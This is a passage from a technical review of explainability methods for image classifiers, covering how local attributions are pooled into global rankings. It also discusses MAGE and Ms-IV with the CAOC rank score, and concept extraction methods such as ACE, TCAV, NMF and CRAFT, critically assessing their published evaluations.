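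Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The mean measures how much the output would change in total if the concept disappeared from every image, and someone checking a face recognition system would want to know about an effect of 0.90. Borda count describes the typical image. A ranking headed by glasses puts first a concept that is missing for eight of these ten people. Borda count is also safer when scores are not comparable between images. If all the scores in one photograph are ten times as large as in the others, that photograph counts ten times as much in the mean but the same as any other in Borda count. Absent concepts cause less trouble in the face study, where Doh and colleagues used Borda count, because face parts such as the nose are visible in nearly every photograph.

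### Choosing pictures to show

The *submodular pick* that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed with LIME selects a few explanations for a person to read. It first gives each concept an importance,

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_{ij}|}$$

which ranks concepts in the same order as the mean absolute score. It then looks for the set of images in which the concepts shown at least once have the greatest total importance. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the image that increases the total most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total.

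In the ten-image example, the algorithm would start with a photograph of someone wearing glasses, because it shows all three concepts. No other photograph would add a new concept. A user with time for one explanation would learn that glasses matter but not that they are rare.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on text, where the same word is easy to recognise in two documents. Participants were better at telling which of two classifiers would work on new data when the algorithm chose the documents than when they were chosen at random. In another test, participants deleted words that they thought a classifier should not use, in three rounds, with new participants taking over the retrained classifiers each time. Over the three rounds, they removed an average of about 200 words per classifier with the algorithm's choices and 157 with random ones, and the algorithm's choices also led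 to better results on new data. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing superpixels by features such as colour histograms, but didn't try it.

*Beyond Local Explanations* uses a similar greedy procedure on images. For each photograph, it searches for minimal sets of parts that keep at least 95% of the class score when everything else is blurred. It then picks the set that accounts for the most photographs, then the one that accounts for the most of the remaining photographs, and so on. The resulting rules covered 99.3% of test images in a collection of car photographs.

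That figure is less impressive than it sounds because one of the best-covered car models needed 17 rules. The collection has only about 42 training photographs per model, so that is roughly one rule for every two or three photographs. Coverage was lower for indoor and outdoor scenes, even though people had labelled all the objects in them. The paper's explanation is that objects such as beds vary much more than car doors, and that the scenes involve 150 concepts instead of nine.

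### NormLIME

NormLIME differs from LIME's submodular pick mainly in how it scores concepts. Let $E_j$ be the set of images whose explanation gives concept $j$ a non-zero weight. The score is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|E_j|}\sum_{i \in E_j} \frac{|a_{ij}|}{\sum_k |a_{ik}|}\,|a_{ij}|$$

The fraction is the concept's share of all attribution in that image. For glasses it is $0.90/1.05 = 0.86$, which gives a score of $0.86 \times 0.90 = 0.77$. The sum is divided by the number of images that use the concept, so the score does not depend on how common the concept is. Glasses would still score 0.77 if they appeared in two of 10,000 photographs.

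Ahern and colleagues also calculate the score for each class separately and tested this version in a survey. Participants saw four maps of the pixels that mattered for a digit and chose the one that best captured the digit's important characteristics. In 83 completed surveys, NormLIME received 939 votes and LIME received 438. Two methods that average the network's sensitivity to each pixel received 151 and 132.

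The gap between NormLIME and LIME is good evidence that pooling matters, because both start from local LIME explanations. However, the baseline differs slightly from the published rule, because Ahern and colleagues took the square root of the summed squares, while Ribeiro and colleagues' formula sums absolute values. The survey also measured which map people preferred, and people may prefer a clear outline of a 3 whether or not the network uses it.

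A second test, which retrained the network, gave more mixed results. Ahern and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked lowest, trained the network again, and measured how much accuracy it lost. With up to half the pixels removed, NormLIME did at least as well as the other methods. SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, matched NormLIME's best result, and both SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME with 60% or more removed. NormLIME had a clearer lead when the removed features were activations from an inner layer instead of pixels. With 80% of them removed, the network lost no accuracy using NormLIME's ranking and 0.3 percentage points using LIME's. Retraining shows which features are useful for the task, and these can differ from the ones the original network relied on.

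### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens's Segment Attribution Tables (SATs) pool heatmaps by named part. For each photograph, the software averages the heatmap over each part's pixels and ranks the parts by the absolute value of that average. It can then average a part's rank over only the photographs in which the segmentation model found it (*relative* pooling), or pool ranks over all photographs and place missing parts last (*absolute* pooling). In the ten-image example, absolute pooling gives the same order as Borda count.

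The glasses problem appears in their real data. DINO-X found hooves in 32 of 100 zebra photographs. With the same heatmaps, hooves had the best average rank of the twelve parts under relative pooling (2.56) but only the ninth best under absolute pooling (7.02). Hinns and Martens report both numbers in their diagrams, which seems wise.

Stripes ranked only eighth under absolute pooling. This may be because SATs average over a part's area, so a small part with a few bright pixels can outrank a large one that contributes more in total. Researchers have to choose whether to sum or average within a region before they pool over images.

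Absolute pooling can also make local methods look more alike than they are. Six kinds of heatmap produced very similar rankings for photographs of Chihuahuas, but Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading. All six used the same segmentation, so a part that DINO-X rarely found ranked near the bottom whatever the heatmaps showed.

One experiment tested whether SATs could reveal a shortcut in networks trained to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark on some of the zebra pictures. When 10% of the zebra training pictures had a watermark, the watermark ranked last of twelve parts. It ranked second at 15% and first at 25%. Accuracy was a much weaker signal of the shortcut. Even at 25%, it differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test pictures with and without watermarks.

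This result is useful, but it doesn't show that pooling can find a concept that is rare in the images being explained, because all the test images used for the tables had watermarks. Only the training images varied. Hinns and Martens had also put "watermark" on the list of parts, so they didn't test whether the method could expose a shortcut that nobody suspected.

### When a pooled score beats a local one

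A pooled score may also help explain a single new image if the local score for that image is noisy. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published study.

Suppose a concept's true effect varies between images with variance $t^2$, and a local method measures each effect with independent noise of variance $s^2$. For a new image, the local score has an expected squared error of $s^2$. The alternative is to ignore the new image and use the average score from $n$ others. This is wrong by $t^2$ because the new image differs from the average, and by a further $(t^2 + s^2)/n$ because the average itself comes from a limited sample:

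$$\text{error of the pooled score} = t^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right) + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

| $n = 200$ | Local error | Pooled error | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores, similar images ($s = 0.10$, $t = 0.05$) | 0.0100 | 0.0026 | Pooled |
| Precise scores, varied images ($s = 0.03$, $t = 0.10$) | 0.0009 | 0.0101 | Local |

With 200 images, pooling does better almost exactly when $t$ is smaller than $s$. Using more than 200 barely helps, because the extra images don't make the new image any more typical.

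The number of regions can therefore determine whether pooling helps. With 13 face parts, KernelSHAP has no sampling noise, so the pooled score cannot have a smaller expected error. With 30 parts, it has to sample, and pooling might reduce the error. Running LIME several times on the same images gives estimates of both $s$ and $t$. The spread between runs on one image gives $s$, and any additional spread between images gives $t$.

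Pooling reduces only the errors that differ from image to image. If a grey filler makes the mouth look too important in every photograph, the average over 200 photographs will have the same bias.

A weighted average of the two scores has a lower error than either score alone. If each score is weighted by the inverse of its error, the combined error is about 0.0020 in the first case and 0.0008 in the second. This is a modest improvement over the better single score, but it avoids the large error in both cases.

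*G–LIME* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) takes this middle course. It first computes a global explanation from a whole dataset, such as the training set, then uses it as a prior, or starting assumption, when fitting the surrogate for a single input. One part of the fit keeps the coefficients close to the global explanation, and another drops weak features. The final ranking is the order in which features enter the surrogate as the penalty is relaxed.

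Li and colleagues report that the results are more stable, consistent and accurate than LIME's. Every run moves toward the same prior, so stability would almost certainly improve even if the prior were wrong for the input. The accuracy claim is therefore more important. For photographs, the method also needs features that match across images, which LIME's superpixels do not provide.

### Local and global SHAP on the same features

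In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compare local and global scores directly, but for text, not images. They studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences from film reviews. They took 32,768 features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained simple classifiers to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution. The local score applied to one sentence, and the global score was the average over 2,000 sentences.

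They checked the scores by ablation, which here means setting one feature to zero. For 100 sentences, they ablated the top 20 features from each ranking and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. They then correlated the scores with the size of the change (importance) and with its sign and size together (direction).

| Measure | Features compared | Local, linear classifier | Global, linear classifier | Local, small neural network | Global, small neural network |
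|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | All | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Importance | Active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction | All | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Direction | Active only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

*Average rank correlation with the effect of ablation. Higher is better.*

Local scores were ahead on both measures when the comparison included all features. But many features with high global scores were inactive in any given sentence, and ablating an inactive feature has no effect, just as removing glasses does nothing to a face without them. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only active features, the local scores no longer led in importance. The difference was not statistically significant with the linear classifier, and the global scores were clearly ahead with the neural network. The local scores had led because they were better at identifying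 which features were present.

Local scores still did better on direction, but this lead is hard to interpret. The local correlations are only 0.14 and 0.09, so most of the gap comes from global scores that point in the wrong direction. Unlike the rules in the ten-image example, this global score averages signed values rather than absolute values. With the linear classifier, it equals the feature's weight times the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 sentences and in a background sample of 100. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so much of that difference may be chance, and an unrepresentative background sample would affect all 100 test sentences in the same way.

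Another complication is that SHAP explained the added classifiers, while ablation measured GPT-2 itself. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one task. It is best read as a warning about comparisons on images, where a global ranking can look bad on single images because its top concepts are absent from them.

### Clustering explanations

An alternative to a single ranking is to group images with similar explanations and rank the concepts within each group. In the ten-image example, the ranking would be glasses, mouth, nose for two people and mouth, nose for the other eight. Grouping also helps with noise, because images within a group vary less. The average effect of glasses over all ten images is 0.18, but the effect is 0.90 for the two people and 0 for the other eight, so only the group averages are accurate for each image.

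Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method of this kind called *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy. It starts from heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through a network and divides it among the pixels. It then groups similar heatmaps, using the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix to judge how clearly the groups separate. A person looks at examples from each group and decides what they have in common.

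For an older type of image classifier that relied on the watermarks in horse pictures, SpRAy produced four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; watermarks in upright pictures; and watermarks in wide ones. Pasting a watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse", which confirmed the shortcut.

Individual heatmaps had already revealed the watermark, so the aeroplane class provides better evidence for clustering. A neural network trained on the same collection accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane images, this padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong, but SpRAy separated out a group in which the network relied on the padding. A bright edge is harder to dismiss as noise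 when it appears across a whole group of heatmaps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, which brings back the matching problem. Hinns and Martens point out that a watermark in four different places would probably form four groups instead of one. The separate groups for upright and wide horse pictures look like an example. SATs avoid the problem by pooling parts by name, but someone has to name the parts first, and it's unlikely that anyone would have listed "padding".

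Rare groups are also hard to find. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a misleading feature, so that other methods could correct the network. The task was deliberately difficult, with little data and very few images that broke the misleading pattern. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. Delzer and Bender still know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

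*Towards Linking Local and Global Explanations for AI Assessments* (Haedecke, Akila and von Rueden, 2024) proposes *concept explanation clusters*, which group the input data and use local explanations to take account of the model's predictions. The clusters are meant to describe each of the model's partial strategies using concepts that people understand, while keeping the local explanations available for inspection. If the groups reflect what the images show as well as where the heatmap is bright, images with the same watermark in different places might stay in one group.

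## Clustering a network's channels and scoring regions by change of rank

Maximum Activation Groups Extraction (MAGE) gets its concepts from the network's channels, whereas pooling by named parts can only rank parts that somebody has named. A companion method, Multiscale Interpretable Visualization (Ms-IV), shows which parts of a photograph matter to a given cluster of channels. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues present the two together, but each can run without the other, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for both.

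### From channels to concepts

The idea behind MAGE resembles a brain-scanning experiment. If an area of the brain lights up for emotional pictures but not during reading, it probably has something to do with emotion. MAGE gives a network pieces of pictures and records which pieces excite each channel:

1. Cut every image into a grid of square patches.
2. Pass each patch through the network as far as the last convolutional layer.
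3. For each channel, find the patch with the largest response, which is the sum of the absolute values in the channel's map.
4. Note the column and row of that patch, and string the coordinates from all the images into one vector per channel.
5. Group the vectors with *k-means*, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. Each group of channels is a concept.

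For channel $j$ and image $i$, let $F_{ij}(x,y)$ be the channel's map for the patch in column $x$ and row $y$. The strongest patch and the channel's vector over $n$ images are

$$(x_{ij},\, y_{ij}) = \arg\max_{(x,y)} \|F_{ij}(x,y)\|_1, \qquad r_j = (x_{1j},\, y_{1j},\, \dots,\, x_{nj},\, y_{nj})$$

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues applied this method to VGG16 and ResNet-18, two convolutional networks they had trained to tell cats from dogs. They used 512 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and recorded the five strongest patches in each photograph instead of one. A channel's vector therefore has $512 \times 5 \times 2 = 5{,}120$ numbers. They chose 9 clusters for VGG16 and 11 for ResNet-18. Each network has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, so a concept contains about 50 channels on average.

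In a small invented example of the clustering, four channels process three photographs, each cut into a 4 × 4 grid of patches. For each channel, the method records only the strongest patch in each photograph.

| Channel | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 2) |
| B | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2) |
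| C | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, 4) | (2, 2, 3, 3, 1, 4) |
| D | (2, 2) | (4, 3) | (1, 4) | (2, 2, 4, 3, 1, 4) |

In photograph 1 the dog is so far away that its whole face fits into one patch, and the four channels look identical, so only the other two photographs distinguish them. A and B are a distance of 1 apart, as are C and D, while every other pair is between 2.8 and 3.2 apart. With $k = 2$, k-means therefore groups A with B and C with D. It does not label the clusters, but someone who looked at the photographs might find that the first pair responds to eyes and the second to muzzles.

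The number of clusters comes from the *elbow method*, which tracks how the total squared distance from the vectors to their cluster centres falls as $k$ grows. Here the total is 9.5 for one cluster, 1.0 for two, 0.5 for three and 0 for four. The curve bends sharply at two, so two is the natural choice. The bend is rarely this clear in real data. With patch sizes of 4, 7 and 14, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues got 9, 8 and 8 clusters for VGG16, and 11, 12 and 10 for ResNet-18. They therefore define a concept relative to the dataset, the number of clusters and the clustering algorithm.

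### What a cluster of channels represents

MAGE groups channels by where they respond, which is only a proxy for what they respond to. A channel for the colour of eyes and one for their shape would end up together, because both peak at the eyes. MAGE also records a channel's strongest patch even when the channel's pattern is absent, so a channel for cats' ears still gets a patch in a photograph of a dog, with coordinates that are mostly noise. Averaging over hundreds of photographs reduces this noise, but it can't separate two patterns that always occur in the same place.

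To test whether people could recognise the clusters, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues took six from each network and used Ms-IV to highlight the relevant parts of 16 photographs per cluster. They asked 24 people which animal part was highlighted, with 13 possible answers. For each cluster, one or two answers drew most of the votes, most often eyes and muzzles. This is reasonable evidence that the clusters are not arbitrary. But a cluster doesn't always correspond to one feature that a person could name. One VGG16 cluster showed ears in cats and the muzzle and eyes in dogs, and another showed eyes in cats and the muzzle and paws in dogs. The same feature can also appear in several clusters, as eyes did.

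MAGE also does not rank its concepts by importance. It produces 9 or 11 concepts, and a separate score is needed to determine which of them the network relies on.

### Counting places in a ranking

Ms-IV starts by setting every channel outside the chosen cluster to zero in the last convolutional layer. It runs this reduced network on the reference photographs of one class, say dogs, and ranks them by their output for "dog", from highest to lowest. Next it sets a patch of one photograph to zero, computes the output again, and finds the photograph's new place. The patch's score is the number of places moved:

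$$\text{CAOC} = |\text{place before} - \text{place after}|$$

CAOC stands for Class-aware Order Correlation, a name from an earlier form of the score, which correlated the whole ranking before removal with the one after. Since only one photograph changes, counting how many places it moves is simpler. Doh and colleagues adapted the score to face embeddings, which have no class output to rank by.

Ms-IV starts with four patches, the quarters of the photograph. It keeps those whose score is at least a set fraction of the highest score, cuts each into four, and repeats until the patches reach a minimum size. It then adds up the scores from all patch sizes and multiplies the photograph by the result, so important parts stay bright and the rest goes dark.

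The argument for scoring regions by change of rank is that removing a patch containing the concept should lower a photograph's rank, because the photograph then has less of the concept than its neighbours. If the photograph doesn't contain the concept, removing a patch may change the output but shouldn't change the rank.

### Crowded and sparse parts of the ranking

Suppose the reference set has nine photographs of dogs, with outputs of 9.0, 7.0, 5.4, 5.3, 5.2, 5.1, 5.0, 3.0 and 1.0.

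| Output before | Drop after removal | Output after | Place before | Place after | CAOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 9.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9.0 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

*An invented example.*

A drop of 0.5 moves the third photograph four places because four others have outputs just below it. The first photograph keeps its rank after the same drop, and even after one nearly four times as large. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues intend this difference, arguing that sparse parts of the ranking are less informative about the model, so changes there should count for less.

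Scoring by change of rank has some merit because the outputs have no natural unit. A drop of 0.5 means little on its own, but it is large if the outputs for typical dog images differ by 0.1, and the change of rank shows this.

But the score can change with the reference set even when the network doesn't. Adding ten more photographs with outputs between 5.0 and 5.3 raises the score in the first row from 4 to 14, although the network, the photograph and the patch are the same. The last row shows a more serious problem. If the network's output for "cat" on that photograph is 0.8, removing the patch changes the network's answer from dog to cat, yet the score is zero because the photograph was already in last place. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues seem to have been aware of the difficulty at the ends of the ranking, since for the naming test they skipped the first 100 places in a ranking of 512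 photographs to avoid sparse positions and possible outliers.

CAOC therefore measures how removing a region changes a photograph's rank among other photographs. This can be useful to know, but it differs from the region's importance to the model's decision.

The reference set also has less influence on a single photograph than the name suggests. If two removals both lower the output, the one with the larger drop moves the photograph at least as many places. CAOC can therefore turn a difference between two patches into a tie, but it can reverse their order only when one removal raises the output. In the example, lowering the fifth of the crowded outputs from 5.0 to 3.5 moves that photograph no places, while raising it to 5.35 moves it three.

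When scores are pooled with Borda count, CAOC and the plain change in output would give similar rankings except for ties and rises. Averaging the scores instead gives more weight to photographs from crowded parts of the ranking. Ms-IV adds up several patch sizes and applies a threshold at each, so its maps can differ somewhat more. Even so, when Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues replaced CAOC with the plain change in their sample photographs, most maps highlighted the same regions. One exception was a dog's paw that only CAOC highlighted.

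### Removing the chosen regions

In their main test of faithfulness, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues used LIME and Ms-IV separately to select the important region in each of 512 photographs of cats and dogs, then removed that region and ran the network again. Removing Ms-IV's region changed the output more than removing LIME's in 72% of photographs for VGG16 and 69% for ResNet-18. It also changed the predicted class more often. For VGG16, the class changed in 8% of photographs with Ms-IV and 3% with LIME, and for ResNet-18, it changed in 8% and 6%.

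The first result is less decisive than it looks because the test resembles Ms-IV's own selection method. Ms-IV removes patches one at a time and keeps those with a large effect, and the test gives higher scores to regions whose removal has a large effect. LIME's coefficients measure something different, as the zebra example showed. The test also counts both rises and falls in output. If one counts only photographs where the class changed or the output fell, the two methods are about equal: 88% for Ms-IV and 86% for LIME with VGG16, and 73% and 76% with ResNet-18.

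The gap in class changes is about ten photographs out of 512 for ResNet-18, which could easily be chance, and about 26 for VGG16, which is harder to dismiss. However, a second test did not reproduce the VGG16 gap. In *Reasoning with trees*, the same three researchers (Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024) reran LIME and Ms-IV as baselines for a newer method, using the same two types of network and 512 photographs of cats and dogs.

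| Share of photographs | LIME, VGG16 | Ms-IV, VGG16 | LIME, ResNet-18 | Ms-IV, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class changed after removal, first test | 3% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Class changed after removal, second test | 7% | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Class changed or output fell, second test | 90% | 82% | 83% | 73% |
| Class changed with only the region visible, second test (lower is better) | 16% | 20% | 30% | 54% |

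LIME's score for VGG16 more than doubled between the two tests, which suggests that settings such as the segmentation or the size of the chosen region matter more than the choice of method. LIME also had about twice as much effect per removed pixel for both networks, so Ms-IV's larger effect in the first test may have come partly from covering more of the photograph. On 10,000 small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection, removing LIME's region changed the predicted class in 31% and 29% of cases for the two networks, compared with 19% and 21% for Ms-IV's region.

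The second study also includes a cleaner test of the rank score. The newer method cuts a photograph into nested regions and can score them either by CAOC or by the plain change in output. Rodrigues and colleagues report both versions for four ways of cutting up photographs, two networks and two collections. In all 16 comparisons, removing the regions chosen by the plain change altered the class more often than removing those chosen by CAOC. With segments based on visible edges and VGG16, for example, the class changed for 31% of the cat and dog photographs with the plain change and 16% with CAOC. The plain change also did better in all 16 comparisons when only the chosen regions stayed visible.

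The segmentation was the same within each pair, so the rank score must have caused the difference. Ties are a likely reason, because CAOC has no basis for choosing a region if no removal moves a photograph in the ranking. These tests favour the plain change because they measure the output on one photograph at a time. Results for effect per removed pixel were mixed, with CAOC ahead in five of the eight comparisons on cats and dogs. But if the rank score were a better guide to what the network depends on, it would probably have won at least some of the 32 comparisons on class changes.

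### Locating parts of birds

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also tested whether a cluster's display points to the same part of the animal in every photograph. They trained both networks to distinguish warblers from sparrows using CUB, a collection of bird photographs with parts such as the beak and tail marked by people. MAGE found 12 clusters in VGG16 and 9 in ResNet-18. For each cluster, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most, used LIME and Ms-IV to highlight a region, and matched the region's centre to the nearest marked part. They counted a centre outside the box around the bird as background.

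| Average over clusters | LIME, VGG16 | Ms-IV, VGG16 | LIME, ResNet-18 | Ms-IV, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 33% | 25% | 39% | 26% |
| Two most common parts, together | 20% | 21% | 15% | 19% |

Ms-IV has a fairly large lead on background, but this counts in its favor only if the network doesn't use the background. If a network uses the branches behind the bird, a good method should find that concept. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues assume a network without such shortcuts, but an accuracy above 95% doesn't rule them out.

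The agreement on parts is low for both methods, and the gap for VGG16 is one percentage point. If the centres that landed on a bird were spread at random over the 15 marked parts, the two most common parts would account for roughly 15% of the 100 photographs. So LIME did no better than chance for ResNet-18, and the other results are only slightly above chance. This may be partly due to the measure, because a region that covers both beak and tail has its centre somewhere on the bird's back. The clusters may also not correspond to bird parts. LIME and Ms-IV displayed the same MAGE clusters, so the test compares two displays and doesn't show whether MAGE finds better concepts than another method would.

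A smaller test on cats and dogs used human labels instead. Twelve people labelled 200 maps, covering five clusters per network with ten photographs each. For one ResNet-18 cluster, Ms-IV highlighted the eyes in seven of the ten photographs, while LIME most often highlighted the muzzle and fur, in two photographs each. For most of the other clusters, the methods differed by two photographs or fewer. The gap in background was much clearer for ResNet-18, where background averaged 10% for Ms-IV and 38% for LIME.

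Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also searched for small changes to 30 photographs that would alter the explanation but not the class. For VGG16, the correlation between the explanations before and after was 0.34 for Ms-IV and −0.02 for LIME. In a second search, they looked for changes that would alter the class but not the explanation. The correlation there was 0.08 for LIME and 0.14 for Ms-IV (lower is better). LIME's better result probably reflects instability more than sensitivity to the class, because its explanations changed almost completely in both searches.

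### Can people spot a biased model?

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on only 100 photographs, 50 of dark cats and 50 of beige dogs, so that colour alone could separate the classes. They showed 24 people pairs of Ms-IV displays, one from this model and one from the normal model, and asked which seemed to highlight only the parts that matter for telling cats from dogs. Participants chose the normal model in 77% of 192 answers, with computer experts choosing it 82% of the time and the others 73%. In each of the eight comparisons, between 14 and 24 people chose it.

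This is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so non-experts can use the displays. The participants saw only Ms-IV, so the result doesn't show that its displays work better than LIME's. They also didn't have to say what was wrong with the biased model. A network trained on 100 photographs is weaker in general, and its highlights may simply have looked messier.

The second study did include LIME and asked people what the highlighted regions showed. Rodrigues and colleagues trained three models on skewed data, in which all the cats were on cushions, all the dogs were next to grids, or all the cats were with people. For each model and explanation method, 34 participants saw five photographs.

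| Participants who named the bias, out of 34 | LIME | Ms-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Cats on cushions | 2 | 5 |
| Dogs next to grids | 2 | 6 |
| Cats with people | 12 | 6 |
| All three | 16 | 17 |

Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that methods with global information did best. The totals for LIME and Ms-IV don't support this, but the three models are not equally informative. On ordinary photographs, the cushion model still recognised 85% of cats and the model trained on cats with people 81%, so it is unclear how much either relied on its shortcut. The grid model recognised only 38% of dogs, which makes it the best test. Six people named the grids from Ms-IV's displays, two from LIME's, and 15 from those of ACE, which clusters pieces of images.

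CAOC, the rank score, does better against the plain change in output here than in the removal tests. With edge-based segments, more participants named the bias for all three models when the display used CAOC than when it used the change in output: 19% against 3% for cushions, 47% against 39% for grids and 36% against 12% for people. With segments based on the network's sensitivity to pixels, CAOC was ahead for one model, behind for another and level for the third. Each display contained only five photographs, so a single photograph in which the cushion happened to stand out could account for much of these gaps.

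## Clustering image pieces and activation vectors into concepts

MAGE groups channels that respond in the same places. A larger family of methods groups pieces of images that produce similar activations. In a table $A$ with one row per piece and one column per channel, MAGE groups the columns and these methods group the rows. Grouping rows allows one channel to contribute to several concepts and gives each concept example pieces that a person can look at.

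### ACE step by step

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of Inception-V3. For each class, the method has five steps:

1. Take 50 training images of the class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. This gives 7,250 pieces.
2. Resize each piece to the network's input size, fill the gaps with grey, and record its activations at a late layer.
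3. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, and keep the 40 pieces nearest each centre.
4. Drop the rare clusters.
5. Score each remaining cluster with TCAV, a measure of how a concept affects the class output.

Step 4 removes clusters such as a patch of grass from a single police van picture. It keeps a cluster if its pieces come from more than half of the images, if it has more than 50 pieces from over a quarter of the images, or if it has more than 100 pieces from any number of images. These rules would probably discard the watermark that appears on about 20% of horse pictures. The watermark would be in about ten of the 50 images, so its cluster would need more than ten pieces per marked image, on average, to be kept.

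ACE also assumes that a piece produces much the same activations when resized and placed on a grey background as it does in the original image. Resizing removes information about scale, and the grey background may itself affect the network.

### How TCAV scores a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV for concepts that a person defines with example pictures. The direction $v$ that represents the concept comes from a linear classifier, as in the earlier example of stripes. For a picture with activations $a$, let $h(a)$ be the network's output for the class. The sensitivity of the output to the concept, and the TCAV score over $n$ pictures of the class, are

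$$S(a) = \nabla h(a) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of pictures with } S(a) > 0}{n}$$

A score of 0.9 means a small step in the concept's direction would raise the class output in 90% of the pictures. Even a meaningless set of examples produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep the concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

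TCAV ignores the size of the effect. Suppose a step towards "stripes" raises the zebra output a lot in 60 of 100 pictures and lowers it slightly in the rest, while a step towards "grass" raises it by a tiny amount in 95. Grass scores 0.95 and stripes 0.60. The score cannot rank concepts in the last layer before the output, because the output there is a fixed weighted sum of the activations. $S(a)$ is therefore the same for every picture, and TCAV is either 0 or 1.

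### ACE's own tests

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the ranking on 1,000 new pictures from the same 100 classes. With only the top five concepts visible, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing them caused errors on more than 80% of the pictures the network had classified correctly. In another test, they pasted examples of a class's top four concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network still correctly classified more than 80% of these collages, so its classifications didn't depend on the parts being in their usual arrangement.

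These early results were encouraging, but the removal test measures the amount removed in concepts rather than pixels. Five concepts can cover most of an object, and removing most of an object usually changes the prediction, no matter how its parts are ranked. Later studies plot accuracy against the share of the image removed.

People found ACE's concepts coherent. Given six image pieces, about 30 participants picked out the one from a different concept 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. When participants named a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. However, ACE sometimes split one concept into several. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts, all with high TCAV scores.

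### Mixtures of concepts

K-means assigns each piece to one cluster, but a piece of a zebra picture can show both stripes and grass. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) describes each piece as a mixture. It looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is close to $A$:

$$A \approx UW, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept, written as a pattern over the channels. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one piece. $W$ is called a *dictionary*, because it translates activations into concepts. In a small invented example with three pictures and three channels,

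$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the first row of $W$ represents stripes and the second represents grass. The first picture contains stripes, the second grass, and the third both. K-means with two clusters would group the third picture with the second, because their activations are closer, and its description of the third picture would leave out the stripes.

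In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show that k-means, NMF and principal component analysis (PCA) all solve this factorisation problem under different restrictions. They compared the three on the last layer of ResNet-50. To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the data and checked how much the concepts changed.

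| Method | Amounts allowed in one picture | Reconstruction error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | One concept only | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | Any mixture, nothing negative | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| PCA | Any mixture, including negative amounts | 0.54 | 0.38 |

*Averages over ten ImageNet classes. Lower is better in both columns.*

NMF is only slightly less accurate than PCA and much more stable. PCA can also miss a dog's head if every picture of the class has one, because it finds directions in which pictures differ. None of these figures measures whether the network uses the concepts it encodes.

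### ICE and CRAFT

ICE, an early method of this type, avoids grey padding by factorising the activations at each position of the network's feature maps instead of those of separate pieces. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, object that ICE treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, describe ICE as factorising one vector per position. The objection is hard to reconcile with this description, because such a vector does not record where it came from.

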